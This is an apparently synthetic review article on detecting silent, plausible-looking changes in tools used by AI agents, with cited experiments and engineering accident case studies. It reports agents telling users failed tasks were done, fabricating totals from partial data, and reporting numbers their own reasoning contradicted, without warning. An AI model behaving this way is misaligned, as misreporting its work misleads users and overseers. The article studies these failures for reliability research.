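# Detecting silent changes in tools that still return plausible outputs

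## What a silent change is and why errors do not reveal it

A silent change alters what a software tool's results mean or contain, while calls to the tool still succeed and its outputs still look plausible. For example, a weather service might switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit without notice, or a search service might start leaving out older records. Programmers have long dealt with this problem, but it has become more pressing with AI agents, programs in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps, picks outside services and builds its answers from what they return. A person who looks up the temperature in Oslo and reads 72 will probably question it, but an agent may pass the number to the next service without anyone checking it.

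### How an agent calls a tool

Here, a tool is a program or service that an agent calls with arguments and whose result it uses. Many tools are APIs (application programming interfaces), which let one program request data or an action from another. The language model only writes text. The code around it, called the harness, runs the tool calls and passes back the results.

The harness first shows the model a list of tools. Each has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which specifies the fields, types and allowed values of the tool's inputs or outputs in machine-readable form. The model picks a tool and writes the arguments, such as the name of a city. The harness sends the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. When the request travels over the web, the reply also includes a status code, such as 200 for success, 404 for something the server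 could not find or 500 for a fault in the server.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for this exchange. Any harness that follows it can list and call the tools of any server that also follows it. When the project released the current version in July 2026, it reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The Model Context Protocol specification's *Tools* page (2026) describes a weather tool whose output schema gives the temperature field the type "number". The unit, Celsius, appears only in the field's prose description. If the server switched to Fahrenheit, a reading of 22.5 would become 72.5, and a harness that validated the reply against the schema would accept it because 72.5 is also a number.

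MCP has two ways to report a problem. A protocol error covers an unknown tool or a malformed request, and a tool can set an error flag in its result when something goes wrong during a call. Both depend on code that detects the problem, and the server that now returns Fahrenheit has encountered no failure to report. Servers can also notify their clients when the list of available tools changes, but a tool whose results change while its definition stays the same does not trigger this notice.

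A loud failure produces an error message, a status code or a timeout. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) distinguishes loud failures, which give the agent an error text, from quiet ones, which return a value of the right type and shape but with the wrong content. Whether a failure is loud or quiet depends largely on whether anyone wrote a rule that a machine can check. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sent slightly altered requests to live commercial services from 27 vendors. When the schema stated the rule in checkable form, such as a list of permitted values, all 111 violations returned an accurate error. When the rule was stated only in prose, 44 of 61 violations failed silently.

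### Six kinds of silent change

| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A meeting length of 60 means 60 minutes | It means 60 seconds |
| Default value | A search without a date range covers all years | It covers the past twelve months |
| Meaning of a code or number | Priority 1 is the highest | Priority 4 is the highest |
| Data source or freshness | A currency tool reads a live feed | It reads last night's copy |
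| Ignored argument | The field "attendees" adds people to an event | The service reads only "guests" and drops "attendees" |
| Shortened result | A query returns all 10,000 matching records | It returns the first 1,000 |

The examples of the meeting length, the priority and the renamed field come from *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which built two versions each of small calendar, task and mail services. Codes and numbers are easy to misread because they don't show which convention applies. Python's standard function for the day of the week counts Monday as 0, while JavaScript's counts Sunday as 0. For the task manager Todoist, Xu and colleagues found interfaces in current use that disagree on whether priority 1 or priority 4 is the most urgent, so an operator who swapped one for another could reverse the priorities in a to-do list without any call failing.

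A changed default is even harder to see from the outside, because it sets the value of an argument that the caller left out. The new value may appear in neither the request nor the reply.

Changes in the data take two forms that look alike to the agent. The tool may have switched to another source or an older copy, or the facts in the same source may have changed. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes a case of the second form, in which a phone number passes from one contact to another between two sessions and an agent that relies on its stored note of the first lookup sends money to a stranger. A fresh lookup would have given the right person. The fault in this case lies in the agent's memory of the tool's answer, so the remedy differs from the one for a switched source.

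Li and colleagues give an example of an ignored argument from a people-search service. A search for vice-presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 people when the caller wrote the range in the vendor's format, with a comma. With a hyphen, it returned 160,884, the same number as with no size filter. Both replies had status 200. Li and colleagues consider the unfiltered result worse than an empty one, which a careful reader might find odd.

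The shortened list in the table's last row adapts an example from *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026), in which the agent receives the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and reports them as "the records". The paper's definition of a silent failure requires that the call appears to succeed, the information is insufficient for the task, and nobody has adequately disclosed the limitation. Cutting the list at 1,000 records is therefore not a silent failure if the tool adequately discloses the cutoff.

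### Changes over time and standing faults

The table has a "before" column, but nobody recorded how the people-search service behaved before Li and colleagues first used it. It ignored the hyphenated range then, and may have done so since its launch. A fault that has always been there is a standing fault. The wider term "silent fault" covers any cause, new or standing, of a wrong result marked as a success.

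Surveys of live services have so far mostly found existing faults rather than changes in behavior. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested 15 public research APIs and found at least one silent fault in 11. Ten ignored a plausible but misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large. Of the 14 whose page limits they could test, six responded to a request for an oversized page with fewer records than requested and no error. These tests cover a single point in time, so they don't show how often a service that worked correctly develops a fault.

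The distinction between a silent change and a standing fault determines which remedies can work and what an experiment can show. Anyone who kept the old results can find a change by comparing them with new ones, but this doesn't work for a standing fault, which has already corrupted the old results. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave language models the output of a broken calculator and watched whether they accepted it. This tests whether a model can recognise a wrong answer from the answer alone, which is a different skill from noticing that a tool has changed. Xu and colleagues came closer to testing whether agents notice a change, because their agents completed a task on one version of a service before encountering the other.

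There is little field evidence on how tools change over time. The most direct comes from *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which recorded the answers of 59 tools on 16 real MCP servers and repeated the same requests eleven times over eleven weeks, with the servers' version numbers held fixed. Seven tools changed their responses. Three of those reported live weather, which is expected to change. Three more returned differently worded error messages after a reinstallation, apparently because it brought in another release of a library whose version had not been fixed. The seventh recommended pages of Amazon's cloud documentation. On a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 1 (maximum difference), its answers scored 0.10 after a day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 from day 55 onwards. The researchers traced the change to the documentation service behind the tool but found no cause, and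 the new recommendations may have been good ones. The study therefore found one plausible silent change among 59 tools, all of them read-only and free to use, which is too little data to estimate a rate. It does show that a tool's behaviour can change while its version number stays the same.

### Methods that adapt after an error

Researchers have built agents that revise their picture of a tool as they go. What sets off the revision is nearly always a failure.

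*Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents ToolEVO, which trains models on tools whose names, parameters and response formats no longer match the documentation. The model explores many possible sequences of calls. After an error message, it reflects on the cause and tries again. If the message includes a newer call to replace a retired one, the model tries the replacement and, if it succeeds, writes a new description of the tool into its own instructions. Because this process starts with an error message, it isn't triggered when the server still accepts an old call but returns the result in a new unit.

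*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has a more general trigger. An evaluator scores each attempt at a task, and after a failing score the model writes a note on what went wrong, which it reads before the next attempt. The loop ends once the evaluator judges the result correct. In principle the evaluator could catch a silent change, and in some of the original experiments it would have, because it compared the agent's answer with a known right answer, which agents at work don't have. In the study's household tasks, one evaluator was a simple rule that called for reflection when the agent had repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. An agent that reads Fahrenheit as Celsius finishes promptly and meets neither condition.

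The design is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) implements a Reflexion agent whose self-reflection starts when the score is zero. Kraishan remarks that such methods assume somebody has already identified the problem. Ren and Zhang find the same gap, which they call "trigger blindness", in systems that maintain an agent's long-term memory. These systems wait for a new document, a version number or a user's correction before they discard an old note. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents' reusable skills, concluded in February 2026 that existing systems largely lacked active detection of such drift.

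### What a hundred successes prove

A short calculation shows how little these triggers have to work with. Suppose an operator puts the chance that a tool has changed since last month at 5%. Calls succeeded 99% of the time before, and if the tool has changed silently they succeed 99% of the time still. Bayes' rule gives the effect of any observation on the odds:

odds of a change afterwards = odds before × P(observation if changed) ÷ P(observation if unchanged)

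The prior odds of a change are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Each success multiplies them by 0.99/0.99, which is 1, so after a hundred successes the probability of a change is still 5%. An occasional error doesn't change the odds either, because its ratio is 0.01/0.01.

If a loud change makes 80% of calls fail, a single error multiplies the odds of that change by 0.80/0.01, or 80. The odds become 80 to 19, a probability of about 81%. A single success multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.99, which lowers the probability from 5% to about 1%. A long run of successes is therefore reassuring, but only about loud changes. If the operator's 5% is split evenly between loud and silent changes, a hundred successes reduce the probability of a loud change to almost zero and leave the probability of a silent change nearly unchanged, at about 2.6%.

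Some changes are only partly silent. A change that altered a unit and also doubled the error rate, from 1% to 2%, would eventually show in the error count. An operator who started out thinking there was a 5% chance that the tool had changed would need to see roughly 750 calls, on average, to raise that estimate to 50%.

Statisticians measure how useful a kind of observation is for detecting a change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) over observations x from the changed tool, where f₀ and f₁ are the distributions of observations before and after the change. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) treats this number as governing the trade-off between a detector's delay and its false alarms (alerts when nothing has changed). *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) states that the divergence is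 zero only if the two distributions are identical. A success flag that is equally common before and after the change has a divergence of zero, so checking the flag on more calls does not help detect the change.

A change can be detected only from an observation whose distribution differs between the old tool and the new one. The returned value may differ in this way even when the status code does not. Suppose the weather tool returned readings above 45 in 0.1% of calls when it used Celsius, and would return them in 90% of calls if it switched to Fahrenheit. A single reading of 72.5 would then raise the probability of a change from 5% to about 98%, even though the call succeeded.

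### Four sources of evidence

Such observations can come from the tool's specification, its past results, relations among its results, and other sources. Schema checks, units, recordings, consistency relations, monitoring and comparison between tools all draw on these.

A tool's schema, its documentation and any expectations its users have written down describe how it should behave. Schema checks compare results with these descriptions, as do unit checks once somebody has attached a unit to each value. These checks don't need past results, so they can detect a long-standing fault as readily as a change. But they can only detect violations of what people wrote down. A schema that requires only a number, for example, will accept 72.5 even if that value is wrong.

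An operator can compare a tool with its past results by storing a set of calls with trusted answers and repeating them later, or by monitoring overall properties of the outputs, such as their average or the share of empty replies. Both methods can detect differences that nobody thought to write a rule against, such as the documentation recommender's drift. But they miss faults that were already present when the records began, and a difference alone doesn't show whether the tool changed or whether what it reports on, such as the weather, did.

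Checking how results relate to each other can help detect a change when nobody knows the right answer. For example, the number of records that meet a condition and the number that fail it must add up to the total. Dip and colleagues stress that in the faults they studied, each reply is consistent with itself, so inspecting one reply cannot reveal the problem and the harness has to send further queries. A change that preserves the relation still passes the check. For example, the day's high remains above the day's low after a tool switches to Fahrenheit.

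Other sources include a second weather service, a thermometer on the wall and the model's own rough expectation of the answer. Sun and colleagues listed conflict between tools among the indirect cues to a silent error. Agreement is weaker evidence when the sources share a supplier, library or assumption that can make them wrong together. For example, two weather sites that buy their readings from the same supplier will both switch to Fahrenheit when the supplier does.

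## What language-model agents notice without help

An agent often already has some of this evidence. Its conversation or notes may contain earlier results from the same tool, and the model can usually estimate roughly what the answer should be. Experiments from 2026 show that agents make poor use of both and often finish a task with a wrong value while reporting success. Most of these experiments put a fault into a tool the agent has never seen working, and very few test whether it notices a change in a familiar tool.

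### Agents that knew the tool before it changed

Xu and colleagues came closest to testing a real change. They used calendar, task and mail services, each with two versions that differed in one detail. Six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3, ran 12,624 episodes, each ending with a task such as scheduling an event. Some agents started this task without experience, while others had just completed a similar one on either the same version (valid experience) or the other version (outdated experience). The experienced agents differed only in the version they had learned on, so any gap in their results comes from the change.

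A service that received a request in the old format replied "accepted", as it did to a correct request. It then ignored the unknown field or interpreted the number according to its new meaning. The agent could still find out what had happened, because each service let it search the current documentation and view the stored record in plain terms, such as "Highest" for a priority.

In one set of tests, the documentation gave the range of a number, such as 1 to 4 for priority, but not which end was the highest. New agents succeeded in 63% of these tasks, because their guess sometimes matched the running version. Agents with valid experience succeeded every time. Agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 23% of tasks, and their first write always used the old meaning. The tool definition, the documentation and the reply looked the same on either version, so only the read tool could provide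 evidence of a change.

The results with complete documentation are more damaging, because those agents could have known about the changes. New agents succeeded in 88–100% of tasks and agents with valid experience in all of them, but outdated experience cut success to between 26% and 49%, depending on the kind of change. The 49% is for changes visible in the tool definition. An agent given a definition that listed a field called "guests" would write "attendees" because that had worked before. One agent noted in its reasoning that the definition no longer listed the duration field, then used the field anyway. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user the job was done.

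Past success seems to have stopped the agents from checking. When only the documentation gave the field names, every new agent searched it before writing, but hardly any experienced agent did. Success with outdated experience fell from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. The gap in success between valid and outdated experience was 53 percentage points when the earlier task was still in the conversation, but 20 to 30 points when the agent relied on a memory file, retrieved notes or a saved script.

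### Reading back after a write

Xu and colleagues then tried several remedies on agents with outdated experience. The system prompt in the table is the standing instruction given before a conversation.

| Added to the final task | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls per task, complete documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% | 4.0 |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | not tested | 3.9 |
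| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation first | 29% | not tested | 4.0 |
| The same instruction in the user's message | 99% | 25% | 3.6 with valid experience |
| The documentation itself in the user's message | 99% | not tested | 2.9 |
| Instruction to read back the stored record and correct it | 91% | 69% | 6.5 |
| Stored record returned after every write | 79% | not tested | 4.6 |

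Announcing the update barely helped, even though the notice gave a date and referred the agent to the documentation. An instruction in the system prompt to search the documentation made things worse. Agents followed it in the earlier task but mostly ignored it in the final one, where 4% searched. Putting the same sentence next to the request made every agent search, but this solved the problem only if the documentation contained the answer.

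Reading back was the only remedy that worked well in both settings. After creating an event, the agent fetches the stored event and compares it with the request. It doesn't need to suspect a change or know what changed. When the tool definition listed the current fields, 94 of the 97 runs that used the old form and then read the record back ended correctly, while 183 of the 184 that used the old form without reading back failed. This habit also explains much of the difference between models. Qwen3.8-Flash read back after every write and succeeded in all of these tasks, while MiniMax-M3 never read back and succeeded in 5%.

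This takes 6.5 model calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 with incomplete documentation, more than twice the roughly 3 calls made by an agent whose experience is valid. Agents need fewer calls when the service automatically returns the stored record, but they don't always read it. In 59 of the 77 failures that remained under this arrangement, the record showed the wrong state and the agent did not write again.

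Reading back the record worked here because the read tools had not changed and described the record in words. If the task service had returned only the number, an agent that wrote priority 1 would have read back 1 and found nothing wrong. The method also does not apply to tools that only supply information, such as a weather service, because there is no write to check. All the changes in this experiment affected what the agent sent, so the experiment does not show how often an experienced agent would notice that a returned temperature had switched units.

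In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on a related problem, handling changes over time. They let 17 coding agents work on a programming task, saved their state partway through, and continued from it twice, once undisturbed and once with a change. GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of the undisturbed continuations and 25% of the changed ones. No agent ever succeeded in both continuations when a tool's interface, permissions or session rules changed. The same was true when an agent had evidence about an earlier state and needed to get new evidence before editing code or declaring the work done.

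These scores reflect more than whether an agent noticed a change. The tool changes made earlier calls invalid, so some of them probably produced errors, and a run also failed if the agent damaged unrelated work while adapting. The stale-evidence cases are closer to a silent change, and they suggest that greater skill at a task doesn't by itself make an agent check whether its information is still current.

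### Wrong values from unfamiliar tools

The remaining experiments used injected faults. Kraishan interfered with one tool call in each trial of 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or trading shares. Some of the affected calls returned an error. Others returned no error but gave a number off by 20 to 60%, a list with one item missing, or a field with the wrong content. Later calls worked normally, so the faults were one-off rather than lasting. Across six models and 1,920 trials, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of cases after an error, in 58.8% after a plausible wrong value, and in 26.8% when the call had in fact succeeded.

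Agents flagged 58.8% of wrong values, but they also flagged 26.8% of right ones. If they would flag 26.8% of results whatever the values, the wrong value prompted a flag in about 44% of the remaining cases: (0.588 − 0.268) ÷ (1 − 0.268). An operator learns little from a flag, because it is only about 2.2 times as likely after a wrong value as after a right one (0.588 ÷ 0.268). If the operator gives a result a 5% chance of being wrong, a flag raises that to about 10%, and no flag lowers it to about 3%. The count covers only doubts that agents put into words, so some agents may have noticed more than they wrote.

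In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used *ToolMaze*, a benchmark of 400 tasks, to test whether agents recover from tool faults. The faulty tools returned either an error or a well-formed but nonsensical output, such as a negative number of items in stock. Each fault affected only the first call or lasted for the whole task. An agent counted as recovered if it retried successfully, switched to another tool, or stopped when no alternative existed. The persistent faults are standing faults because the agents had not used the tools before.

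The nine models recovered from 81% of temporary errors and 38% of persistent ones. The paper reports an average gap of "37.15%" between recovery from errors and recovery from wrong content. This figure is in percentage points, and it averages a gap of 53.75 for temporary faults and 20.54 for persistent ones. The models therefore recovered from wrong content about 28% of the time when the fault was temporary and 18% when it was persistent. In relative terms, the average fall was 62%. The smaller gap for persistent faults is not reassuring, because agents recovered from so few persistent errors that the rate had less room to fall.

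These agents also had help from their prompt, which warned them that tools might fail and outlined ways to recover. Without that prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed under 6% of tasks in which tools temporarily returned wrong content, compared with 28% with it. Kraishan instead added a single line asking the agent to check whether each result was what it expected, and detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6% for the two models that received it. The recovery advice may explain why the results differ, but so may differences in the models and tasks.

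### Partial data

Some tool faults lead agents to fabricate answers much more often than others. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, compared nine kinds of fault on real files, databases and a local web server, in 2,100 runs with four agents. They called an answer fabricated if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value as fact. When the tool refused access to a file, 15% of runs ended in a fabrication and 78% in an honest report of failure or no answer. When it returned only part of the data, 38% ended in a fabrication. One agent that had received half the rows reported total revenue "across all rows" as 32,000, when the correct figure was 48,750.

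To test whether the missing data caused the fabrication, the researchers kept the point of the fault fixed and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35% of runs when the tool returned partial data, 20% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16% when it explicitly refused. The agents seldom tested what they had received. When the tool returned partial or malformed data, they repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. Repeating it would not have restored the missing data, since the fault persisted, but a different query might have exposed the gap.

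An instruction never to invent values reduced fabrication overall, from 17.3% to 13.7%, but on partial data the rate stayed at about 40%. An agent that doesn't know its data is incomplete has no reason to think it is inventing anything. A second, stronger model that supervised the agent did little better on partial data, lowering fabrication from 38% to 32%. It began its step-by-step review only after an error had appeared, and in 224 of 324 such runs it never intervened. Reflexion and ToolEVO have the same gap.

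### Doubting a result and reporting it anyway

Agents often don't act on the faults they notice. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models three tools that returned wrong content from the start, so the study tests standing faults rather than silent changes. The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the wrong content reached the final answer. The override rate is the same share, counted only on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool.

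| Tool | What was wrong | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A once-true or easily confused answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent that summarises documents | One false main claim | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | Numbers multiplied or divided by 1.01 to 2, half with the sign reversed | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models can name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several answered "Albert II" after reading altered search results. When the search results gave an unrelated value, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, that value still appeared in 12.6% of answers. Larger models did only somewhat better. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted roughly half of the plausible wrong answers and abandoned a correct answer of their own in 33–40% of cases.

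The models' reasoning shows that many had noticed the problem. Two Qwen reasoning models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the calculation runs in which they went on to report the wrong number. In at least roughly two thirds of those runs, they had also written down the right number. Yet across search and calculation, only 4.2% of the answers with wrong content included a warning to the user. The internal activations of three models also contained information about the errors, since a simple classifier trained on them could tell wrong calculator output from correct output almost perfectly.

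How the models received the wrong number also mattered. Six models adopted the same wrong output in 1.8% of the calculation tasks when it was presented as information from the user, and in 40.2% when it came from a tool call. The agents' access to tools also differed, so the source of the number alone may not explain the gap. For web search, the two rates were nearly equal. Still, the models could clearly do the arithmetic needed to reject many of the numbers they accepted from the code executor.

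It is uncertain whether more reasoning helps. In Kraishan's matched pairs, the reasoning models flagged problems less often than the non-reasoning models, by 9 percentage points. But Kaynar and colleagues found that fabrication rose from 17% to 26% when they stopped agents from writing out their reasoning, and Yang and colleagues found that the reasoning versions of two Qwen models adopted plausible wrong content less often. Kaynar and colleagues' test is more direct because it switches reasoning off in the same agent, so the evidence slightly favours reasoning as a safeguard. The safeguard is weak, though, because the Qwen models often reasoned their way to the right number and then reported the wrong one.

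### The cost of distrust

An agent should accept a tool's output when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. People give agents tools to supply information the model lacks, such as today's temperature or the contents of a company's database, so an agent that rejects every surprising output will also reject correct ones. An experiment that measures only how often agents reject faulty outputs can give a high score to an agent that ignores its tools altogether.

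*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tested small models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 542 factual questions, first without a tool and then with a tool answer known to be right or wrong. This was again a standing fault. Four instruction-trained models usually followed the tool whether it was right or wrong. They kept their own correct answer against a wrong tool in only 6.5–17.1% of cases, and replaced their own mistake with a correct tool answer in 86.0–93.1%.

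Training can shift this balance, sometimes at a steep price. After one form of fine-tuning, the model Mistral-7B kept its correct answer in 53.4% of cases instead of 10.9%, but followed a correct tool in only 57.9% instead of 86.0%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the tool is to blame. Take the cases in which model and tool disagree and one of them is right, and let w be the share in which the model is right. Then:

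accuracy = w × (rate of keeping a correct answer) + (1 − w) × (rate of following a correct tool)

Accuracy is the same before and after training when w ≈ 0.40, so the training raises accuracy only if the tool is at fault in more than 40% of the disagreements. With a good tool that is at fault in 5% of them, accuracy would fall from about 82% to 58%. However, the same training raised both rates for gemma-2-9b, the first from 9.2% to 26.9% and the second from 86.3% to 91.8%.

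Prompts involve a milder version of the same trade-off between resisting wrong results and using correct ones. Yang and colleagues told six models to compare tool results with what they already knew. In web search, the models adopted wrong answers less often (67.6% of the time, down from 75.4%), but their accuracy with correct results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling the models to verify conflicting results through further tool calls reduced adoption less, to 70.0%, but did not lower accuracy. Marking the search results as low in reliability reduced adoption to 70.3%.

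Sun and colleagues found the same tension in a 2024 experiment with a broken calculator. A short disclaimer raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when the model reasoned step by step. But when the researchers asked models only to accept or reject each output, such cues made the smaller models reject many correct ones. Those models are long out of date, but tests still need to include correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

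### What artificial faults can and cannot show

The advantage of injected faults is that the researcher knows the right answer and can run the same task with and without the fault, so a difference in the outcome has a known cause. Researchers can rarely do this with natural failures. Singh and colleagues, who audited an existing collection of scientific tools, point out that a silent failure can arise anywhere between the agent, the code that wraps a service and the service itself, and often cannot be attributed to the tool alone.

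An injected fault differs from a natural change in ways that affect the results. Most basically, the agent usually has no history with the tool, so it has no earlier results to compare with and lacks the habit that stopped agents from checking in the experiment with two versions. Giving the agent an invented history can also distort the results. When Xu and colleagues wrote the earlier task themselves and included a read-back step, agents copied that step and succeeded in 88% of tasks after the change, compared with 46% when the agents had done the earlier task themselves. A study that used such a script would have missed most of the failures.

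The correct results around a one-off fault may contradict it, whereas a lasting change, such as a switch to Fahrenheit, alters every reading in the same way. But a lasting change also gives the agent many chances to notice. Errors made for experiments may also be more persuasive than accidental ones. Yang and colleagues, for example, used a language model to work the wrong answers smoothly into the search results.

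Test designers also tend to leave the correct answer where the agent can find it. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a data-analysis tool matches a plausible amount to the wrong shop, but the agent can still find the correct pair in the source table. Similarly, an override rate covers only questions that the model can answer without the tool. In ordinary use, many results have no such check, and adoption in the search tests was higher for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change.

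In a rare test with errors that nobody planted, Sun and colleagues also asked two models to judge the output of a household robot's object detector and action planner. The best F1 scores, which penalize both missed errors and false alarms, were 69 and 65 out of 100. On the deliberately broken calculator, the best model judged 97% of outputs correctly. The tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but these results give no reason to expect natural errors to be easier to spot than planted ones.

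The experiments therefore support a qualitative conclusion better than any particular rate. An agent that reports a number even when its own correct calculation contradicts it is unlikely to question a number it cannot calculate. The rate at which agents in daily use would miss a real change is unknown, and would depend on the tool, what the agent remembers and how often it checks its work.

### How silent failures came to light in one live system

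*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) provides the best record from practice. It covers a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent its owner digests and alerts, and it documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in which the system failed while its automated indicators showed nothing wrong. The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. Few involved a changed tool. More often, a component suppressed an error, somebody forgot a deployment step, or the code made a false assumption about its environment. In one case, a component failed to find a file and ran in an unfiltered mode for five days.

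The fabrication found in laboratory tests also occurred in an incident that no researcher had set up. A logging mistake gave a language model the text of an error message instead of notes on current events. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the system delivered it as a routine digest.

A person caught about 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing something odd, such as a digest that looked shallow. The system's 4,286 unit tests found almost none, partly because a failure caught by a test would never have become a silent incident. Wu also warns that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive owner. Even a reader like that would have more trouble spotting a total computed from half the rows than a shallow digest.

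Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the automated checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them. In 12 cases, the failure involved something no existing check covered. Checks written afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of the incidents from recurring. Another 67 checks had run an empty piece of code for months and reported success each time. This fault was discovered when a new check failed to flag a deliberate violation.

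## Unit and meaning mismatches in engineering accidents

Records of AI agents seldom show who first noticed a wrong value and what they did about it. Official inquiries into older engineering accidents often do, because investigators could question the people involved and read their files. In each of the three accidents below, one part of a system passed on a valid number or setting that another part interpreted differently.

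### Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study Martian weather and lost it on 23 September 1999, as it fired its engine to enter orbit. During the flight, the spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters to slow the flywheels that controlled its orientation. Each firing also nudged it off course, so the navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had to allow for the effect. They used figures from a file that the spacecraft engineers sent them, which was produced by software on the ground.

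According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), a file gave each thruster's impulse (force multiplied by time) in pound-force seconds, although the interface specification required newton-seconds. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so an impulse of 4.45 newton-seconds appeared in the file as 1, which the navigation software treated as 1 newton-second. The software reported no error because the value was a valid number. The navigators assumed metric units because the specification required them. The investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software end to end against that specification.

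The investigators counted more obvious faults in the same file among the reasons the team didn't find the cause quickly. For the first four months of the flight, format errors and incorrect data on the spacecraft's orientation made the file unusable. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, e-mailed the navigators when a firing was taking place, and the navigators estimated its effect themselves. They began using the repaired files in April 1999. Within a week it was clear that the figures understated the effect of the firings, when the spacecraft was still about five months from Mars.

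The error was hard to measure from Earth. The navigators relied on the Doppler shift of the radio signal, which shows only motion towards or away from the observer, and most of the thrust acted at right angles to that line. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, so small errors added up. Sunlight pushed unevenly on the spacecraft's lopsided solar array, and nobody had told the navigators that the project had dropped a daily half-turn meant to cancel this effect.

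The spacecraft also calculated the same velocity changes on board, in the correct units, and transmitted them to Earth. The navigators didn't know this until long after launch. NASA's investigators thought that comparing these values with the tracking data early on might have exposed the problem.

As the spacecraft approached Mars, the warnings became stronger. Course estimates based on Doppler data alone consistently put it closer to the planet than the other estimates did. The planned lowest altitude was 226 km. In the final week the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and about an hour before the engine burn to as little as 110 km. The spacecraft could survive down to 80 km. After the loss, a calculation with the units corrected gave 57 km.

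The navigators had raised their concerns by e-mail instead of through the project's formal procedure for reporting anomalies, which would have required someone to resolve them. The investigators' second report, NASA (2000), also describes staff who hesitated when asked who the mission manager was. Shortly before arrival, the team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the spacecraft's path, but they had not prepared one and had no time left to carry it out. On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and the unit error was discovered two days later.

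### Air Canada Flight 143, 1983

On 23 July 1983, an Air Canada Boeing 767 flying from Montreal to Edmonton via Ottawa ran out of fuel in the air. The captain, an experienced glider pilot, landed it without engine power on a disused military airfield at Gimli, Manitoba, and everyone got out safely. The public inquiry's *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry* (Lockwood, 1985) examines how the crew came to take off with less than half the fuel they needed.

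The aircraft's fuel gauges were blank. A technician in Edmonton had got them working the night before by switching off one channel of a faulty processor. In Montreal, another technician switched the channel back on for a test, then was distracted by the fueller's arrival and left it on. The rules prohibited take-off with blank gauges, but the captain believed the aircraft had been flying that way with permission. He and his first officer worked with the technicians to calculate the fuel by hand. They measured the depth of the fuel in the tanks with sticks, converted the depth to litres with a printed table, and then had to convert litres to kilograms.

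For this last step, they asked the fueller for the "specific gravity" and he gave them 1.77, the weight of a litre of fuel in pounds. That was the right factor for every other type of aircraft in Air Canada's fleet, but the new 767 measured fuel in kilograms, for which the factor is about 0.8. The fuel company supplied the same kind of figure for all of the airline's aircraft, and the crew assumed it was right for theirs.

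| Step | As calculated in Montreal | Correct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel in the tanks | 7,682 litres | 7,682 litres |
| Its weight | 7,682 × 1.77 = 13,597, taken as kg | 7,682 × 1.77 ÷ 2.2 = 6,180 kg |
| Shortfall from the 22,300 kg required | 8,703, taken as kg | 16,120 kg |
| Fuel to add | 8,703 ÷ 1.77 ≈ 4,900 litres | 16,120 × 2.2 ÷ 1.77 ≈ 20,000 litres |

Dividing by 2.2 converts pounds to kilograms. The fueller suggested rounding the amount up to 5,000 litres, a quarter of what the aircraft needed. The aircraft therefore left Montreal with roughly 10,200 kg of fuel instead of 22,300 kg.

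The captain checked the figures with his own slide rule and correctly found no arithmetic errors, but repeating the calculation could not have revealed that the conversion factor was wrong. Suppose the tanks already contain V litres, the flight needs a weight R of fuel, and the crew uses a conversion factor c. They add (R − cV) ÷ c litres, which brings the total to R ÷ c litres. To check the result, they multiply the total by c, which gives R whatever the value of c. The check can therefore catch a slip in the arithmetic or a delivery of the wrong amount, but not a wrong factor. In Montreal, 12,682 litres times 1.77 gave about 22,450, just above the target.

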